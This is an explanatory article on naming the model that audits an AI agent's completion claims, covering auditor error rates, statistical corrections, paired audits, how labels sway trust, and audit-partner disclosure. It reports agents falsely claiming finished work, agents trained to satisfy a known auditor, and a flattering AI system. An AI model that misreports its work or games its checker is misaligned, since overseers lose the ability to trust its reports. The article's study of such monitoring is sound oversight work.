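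The prompts are more informative than the model names. Lima et al. (2026), in *Agentic AI for Robot Control*, describe the auditor as a check for hallucinated completion. It must choose between three answers: the goal is achieved, the agent made a good attempt but should stop, or the agent should continue. Its prompt tells it to rely on the log and the recorded state of the surroundings, not on the agent's claims alone. But according to the agent's prompt, the robot can't sense whether it is holding an object, so if the task is to pick up a screwdriver, the auditor has to infer success from the reported result of the pick action. Lima et al. also found the system highly sensitive to how its prompts specified the task, which is a good reason to keep the exact text.

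Even DFKI's record doesn't give a dated revision of o4-mini, and it describes a configuration rather than a single verdict. In their study of benchmark errors, Dong and colleagues used two models as labellers. They recorded one as GPT-5.5, run through version 0.144.5 of Codex's command-line program, but the other only as Claude Sonnet, without the exact revision. Anyone who wants to repeat the second set of labels has to guess which Sonnet to use.

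Recording which model gave a verdict takes little work. The UK AI Security Institute's *Model Grading*, a guide to the institute's evaluation toolkit Inspect, shows how a developer can name several models as graders and let the majority decide. Inspect stores each model's vote with the score. *Scoring Protocol v1*, from FlowMCP, a small open project that grades descriptions of software tools, includes a score record that lists the model, the surrounding software and its version, and the protocol version.

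### What the name makes possible

Separating the auditor from the agent seems to help, as RUIBench showed, but the choice of auditor also seems to matter. All of Li's auditors were separate from the agents they judged, and their error rates still differed widely. Some developers nonetheless think that the auditor's identity hardly matters. In *Completion evaluator*, which documents a small goal-loop project, Nuko Nova Dynamics attributes the benefit to separating the decision from the agent's own account, and expects any separate model to provide it, even another instance of the agent's model.

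On Li's customer-service conversations, GPT-5 mini accepted 81% of the successful attempts and 57% of the failed ones, while GPT-6 Sol accepted 21% and 7%. Suppose that 70% of an agent's completion claims are true. Then 77% of the claims that GPT-5 mini accepts are true, compared with 88% of those that GPT-6 Sol accepts. About half of the claims that GPT-5 mini rejects are true, compared with two-thirds of those that GPT-6 Sol rejects. A user should therefore hesitate more before sending the agent back to work if the rejection came from GPT-6 Sol than if it came from GPT-5 mini.

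When a verdict names both the agent's model and the auditor's, a team can also find cases where a weak auditor accepted a much stronger agent's work, and audit those again. If an auditor later proves unreliable, the team can find its old verdicts. For example, if 2,500 of a team's 10,000 stored acceptances came from the unreliable auditor, the team has to re-examine only those 2,500 tasks, rather than re-examining all 10,000 or working out from old settings which model was in use on which day. Re-examining a task still requires the transcript or the finished work.

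A model's name doesn't guarantee that the model stayed the same. Li notes that providers can change a model, its hidden instructions or its sampling settings without notice. When Li had the three main auditors judge 100 patches a second time with the same prompt, 86% to 91% of the verdicts matched the earlier ones. The experiment can't show whether the mismatches came from chance or from changes at the provider. A company that re-audits old work with the same model should therefore expect some verdicts to change even if nothing was wrong with the first audit.

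A team can check for changes in the auditor by periodically having it judge a fixed set of labelled attempts. This can't reveal errors the auditor makes because of a new agent's work, since the set contains none of that work.

### Why old error rates mislead on a new agent

Suppose a team has measured its auditor's acceptance rates on the current agent and now wants to know how much better a new version is. If p is the share of tasks the new version really finishes, then

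share accepted = p × true acceptance rate + (1 − p) × false acceptance rate

Solving for p gives

p = (share accepted − false acceptance rate) ÷ discrimination

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which recovers the true success rate exactly if the two acceptance rates are correct for the agent being audited. Evaluators may be tempted to reuse the old version's rates because measuring them again requires new reference outcomes.

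In the following invented example, the auditor accepts 90% of each version's finished tasks, but it accepts more of the new version's unfinished tasks.

| | Old version | New version | Gain |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| True success rate | 50% | 60% | 10 points |
| Finished tasks accepted | 90% | 90% | |
| Unfinished tasks accepted | 20% | 34% | |
| Share of all tasks accepted | 55% | 67.6% | 12.6 points |
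| Corrected with the old version's rates | 50% | 68% | 18 points |
| Corrected with each version's own rates | 50% | 60% | 10 points |

Without any correction, the team overestimates the gain by 2.6 points. After correcting with the old rates, it overestimates the gain by 8 points.

The uncorrected figure is closer because two errors partly cancel. The auditor wrongly accepts an additional 14% of the new version's unfinished tasks, which make up 40% of the total, and this adds 5.6 points. But the auditor's discrimination of 0.7 also shrinks the real gain from 10 points to 7. The correction restores the lost 3 points, but it also divides the 5.6 by 0.7, which raises it to 8.

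Li measured how often this happens on 20 pairs of agent configurations from SWE-bench Verified, most of them a model and its successor, using three auditors for a total of 60 comparisons. Reusing the old version's rates made the result worse in 59 of them and raised the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. The auditors' median discrimination on these pairs was only 0.19 to 0.38, so the correction multiplied any change in their errors by roughly three to five.

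Chance explains part of the increase, because the correction also magnifies the sampling error in the measured rates. In simulations where the auditor's errors didn't depend on the agent, reusing old rates multiplied the average error by about 1.7, compared with 5.2 in the real data. The increase also depends on the auditor. For Claude Opus 5.5, which judged only part of the set, the error rose from 3.5 to 5.2 points.

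Error rates apply to a particular auditor and agent together, so the auditor's name alone isn't enough to look up the right ones. An upgrade to either the auditor or the agent can make the rates wrong.

### Checking both versions on the same tasks

Li proposes a paired audit instead. The word "audit" here means finding the reference outcome, not asking a model for a verdict. The team draws some tasks at random and finds the reference outcome of both versions' attempts at each one. The model auditor judges both versions on all the tasks, including those in the sample. The estimate then combines the two sources:

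estimated gain = real gain in the sample + w × (judged gain on all tasks − judged gain in the sample)

The weight w is larger when the auditor's verdicts follow the real differences more closely. Suppose the team checks 80 of 500 tasks, and the new version scores 15 points higher on those 80. By the auditor's verdicts, the gain is 17.5 points on the same 80 tasks but only 12.6 on all 500, which suggests that the sample happened to favour the new version. With a weight of 0.3, the estimate becomes 15 + 0.3 × (12.6 − 17.5), or about 13.5 points.

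Because the team draws the sample at random, the difference in brackets averages zero over many possible samples, whatever mistakes the auditor makes. With a fixed weight, the auditor can reduce the effect of an unlucky draw but can't bias the result in favour of either version. Li treats 40 tasks as a rough minimum, because choosing the weight from a smaller sample makes the uncertainty look smaller than it is.

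The gains are modest. With 80 checked tasks on SWE-bench Verified, the auditor's verdicts narrowed the 95% confidence interval by about 5%, from 14.9 to 14.2 points. On AgentRewardBench, they narrowed it by 13%. Li also calculates that a team would need 217 tasks without an auditor's verdicts, and 202 with them, to detect a 5-point difference between two versions that get different results on a quarter of 300 tasks.

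The auditor saves so little because two versions of an agent mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks. Only the tasks where their results differ help show which version is better, and the auditors in Li's study were worse at judging those. Intervals based only on the auditor's verdicts were also unreliable, containing the real difference in 80% of Li's SWE-bench comparisons instead of the intended 95%. Li therefore recommends using the verdicts to decide which comparisons deserve a proper check.

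The paired audit also helps a team judge how far to trust single verdicts. The team can compare the auditor's verdicts on the new version's work with the reference outcomes for that work and calculate up-to-date acceptance rates.

### How people might react to the name

One objection to naming the auditor is that people may trust a verdict because it comes from a famous model, even if that model is bad at this kind of audit. No published experiment seems to have tested whether knowing which model gave a completion verdict changes how people rely on it, and the closest studies are about other kinds of labels.

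Many studies of source labels compare human sources with AI. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people rated commenters' trustworthiness at 3.69 on average when the commenters were labeled human and 2.93 when they were labeled AI. *LLM or Human?* (2026) reviews several studies in which readers liked a text less after learning that a model wrote it. We can learn little from these results about completion audits, whose users already know that a model gave the verdict.

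*How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) found that a label can change how closely people examine advice. Participants noticed differences between styles of advice most clearly when the label was "AI", and mainly noticed differences in readability when it was "Expert". A prestigious model name might likewise make users read the auditor's reason less carefully, though the participants only rated short texts and made no real financial decisions. A wrong label may also make it harder for people to match their trust to the quality of the advice, according to the same study. This could happen if a verdict record still shows the old auditor's name after someone has switched models.

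Leaving out the model's name wouldn't stop people from trusting wrong verdicts. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), bots gave verdicts on news headlines, and people's trust in the headlines shifted even when the verdict was wrong. In one of the two experiments, the shift for true headlines also depended on how far the bot's politics seemed to be from the participant's own.

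Specific information may do more than a bare label. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on 2,610 people who used a flattering AI system. A label that only identified the system as AI made no measurable difference to how people saw it. Labels that warned of its flattery lowered their trust slightly, but the system influenced them just as much. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that a source label "does not supply evidence about the artifact; it supplies a category." For a completion verdict, the missing evidence includes how often this auditor accepts unfinished work. It makes sense to show that figure next to the model's name, though the warning-label study suggests that some users will see it and still accept the verdict.

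The name can also sway a model that reads the verdict. In Brown and colleagues' experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 deferred to an opinion roughly twice as often when it came from an expert as when it came from an earlier model auditor. If a second auditor will check the first one's work, the software can keep the first auditor's name in the record but leave it out of what the second auditor reads.

### Fitting an agent to a known auditor

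If developers know which auditor will judge their agent, they could train the agent until that auditor accepts its work, whether or not the work is finished. Li points to earlier research in which a model trained against a fixed automatic scorer eventually got worse at the real task while its score kept rising. Similarly, training on human ratings can make human evaluators more likely to approve a model's wrong answers.

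Keeping the auditor's name secret does little to prevent an agent from being trained to satisfy the auditor. A developer who can submit work and see the verdicts can train against them without knowing which model gives them. The name mainly helps outsiders, who could use it to practise on their own copy of the auditor. A company that audits agents from outside suppliers might therefore keep the name secret until the audit is over and then put it in the record. Inside a single company, the people who train the agent will usually know the auditor anyway. They can check for overfitting by comparing verdicts with reference outcomes on a random sample of recent work. If the false acceptance rate has risen since the last training run, the agent may have learned to satisfy the auditor.

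### What happened when financial auditors had to give names

Financial regulators have debated a similar question. Since 2017, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States, has required audit firms to name the partner in charge of each audit (Rule 3211). According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (2024), supporters expected the rule to make partners more accountable and let investors judge their track records. Opponents doubted that it would improve audits.

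The evidence is mixed. *What's in a Name?*, by Lauren Cunningham and three colleagues, compared changes at the affected companies with changes in several control groups, including one of companies that had already disclosed their partners' names. CFO Dive reported that the researchers couldn't detect a significant change in audit quality that they could attribute to the rule. Eight of their nine measures of quality showed no significant effect, according to CPA Practice Advisor.

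*Audit partner identification and characteristics* found the opposite for the first year: better audits, higher fees and shorter delays. *U.S. Audit partner identification and auditor reporting* (2022) found that auditors more often warned that a company might not survive, and that more of these warnings were false alarms. Investors seem to have expected the rule to help. *Investor reaction to the audit engagement partner disclosure rule* found that share prices rose unusually on news that made the rule more likely, though this doesn't show whether the rule helped.

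The accountability argument applies poorly to models. An audit partner may work more carefully, or more defensively, when the public can see who signed, but a model has no career to protect. Its developer does have a reputation to protect, and might respond by making the model stricter, which would lead it to reject more finished tasks. The track-record argument applies better. A partner signs only a few audits a year, and it may take years to learn that one was wrong. A model can judge thousands of tasks in a day, and a team can check a random sample of them within the week. But the team can build a track record for the model only if the verdicts name it.

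### A specimen verdict record

The record below is for the date-conversion task. Its models and figures are invented. The acceptance rates come from a check of 80 recent claims by the new version in the earlier example.

| Field | Specimen entry | Why it belongs in the record |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Objective and verdict | "The whole test suite passes after the last code change, and existing tests are unchanged": accepted, because message 84 shows a full passing run | The verdict applies only to this wording, and a reader can check the reason |
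| Auditor | Model S, revision of 3 August 2026, low reasoning effort, called on 6 October | Identifies which old verdicts to re-examine if this auditor proves unreliable, or if the provider changes the model |
| Agent | Model B, revision of 14 September 2026, with the version of the coding software | Shows whether a weak model passed a strong one's work, and whether the error rates below apply |
| Evidence seen | Messages 1 to 84, including test output and the list of changed files; final files not opened | Shows which failures the auditor had no chance of noticing |
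| Tools | None | Distinguishes a test run that the auditor read about from one that it carried out |
| Prompt | Version 7, with a link to the full text | Shows what the auditor was looking for and how strict it had to be |
| Known error rates | On 80 checked claims by this agent revision, accepted 43 of 48 true ones and 11 of 32 false ones | Tells the user how much an acceptance is worth |

The prompt should be reported too, because the auditor may have answered a different question from the one the user has in mind. On Li's retail conversations, the agent running on GPT-4o scored 17.8 points higher than the one running on Claude in GPT-6 Sol's verdicts, but 9 points lower when scored from the final databases. GPT-6 Sol had been prompted to assess compliance with company policy as well as the result. A user who saw only the auditor's name and its decisions would probably have picked the agent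 that completed fewer requests.

The error rates should appear as counts, because percentages alone don't show how few cases they rest on. Eleven wrong acceptances out of 32 is 34%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between 20% and 52%. The same counts show that 43 of the 54 claims the auditor accepted, or about 80%, were true. That figure applies to new claims only if the agent's work and its success rate stay about the same. Li recommends publishing both error rates for every agent version alongside its judged score.

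The software already has most of the other fields when it calls the auditor, so it can fill them in automatically. Only the error rates take much work, because someone has to check whether a sample of tasks was really finished. If nobody has done that for the current agent, the error-rate field should read "not measured", even if good figures exist for the previous version.
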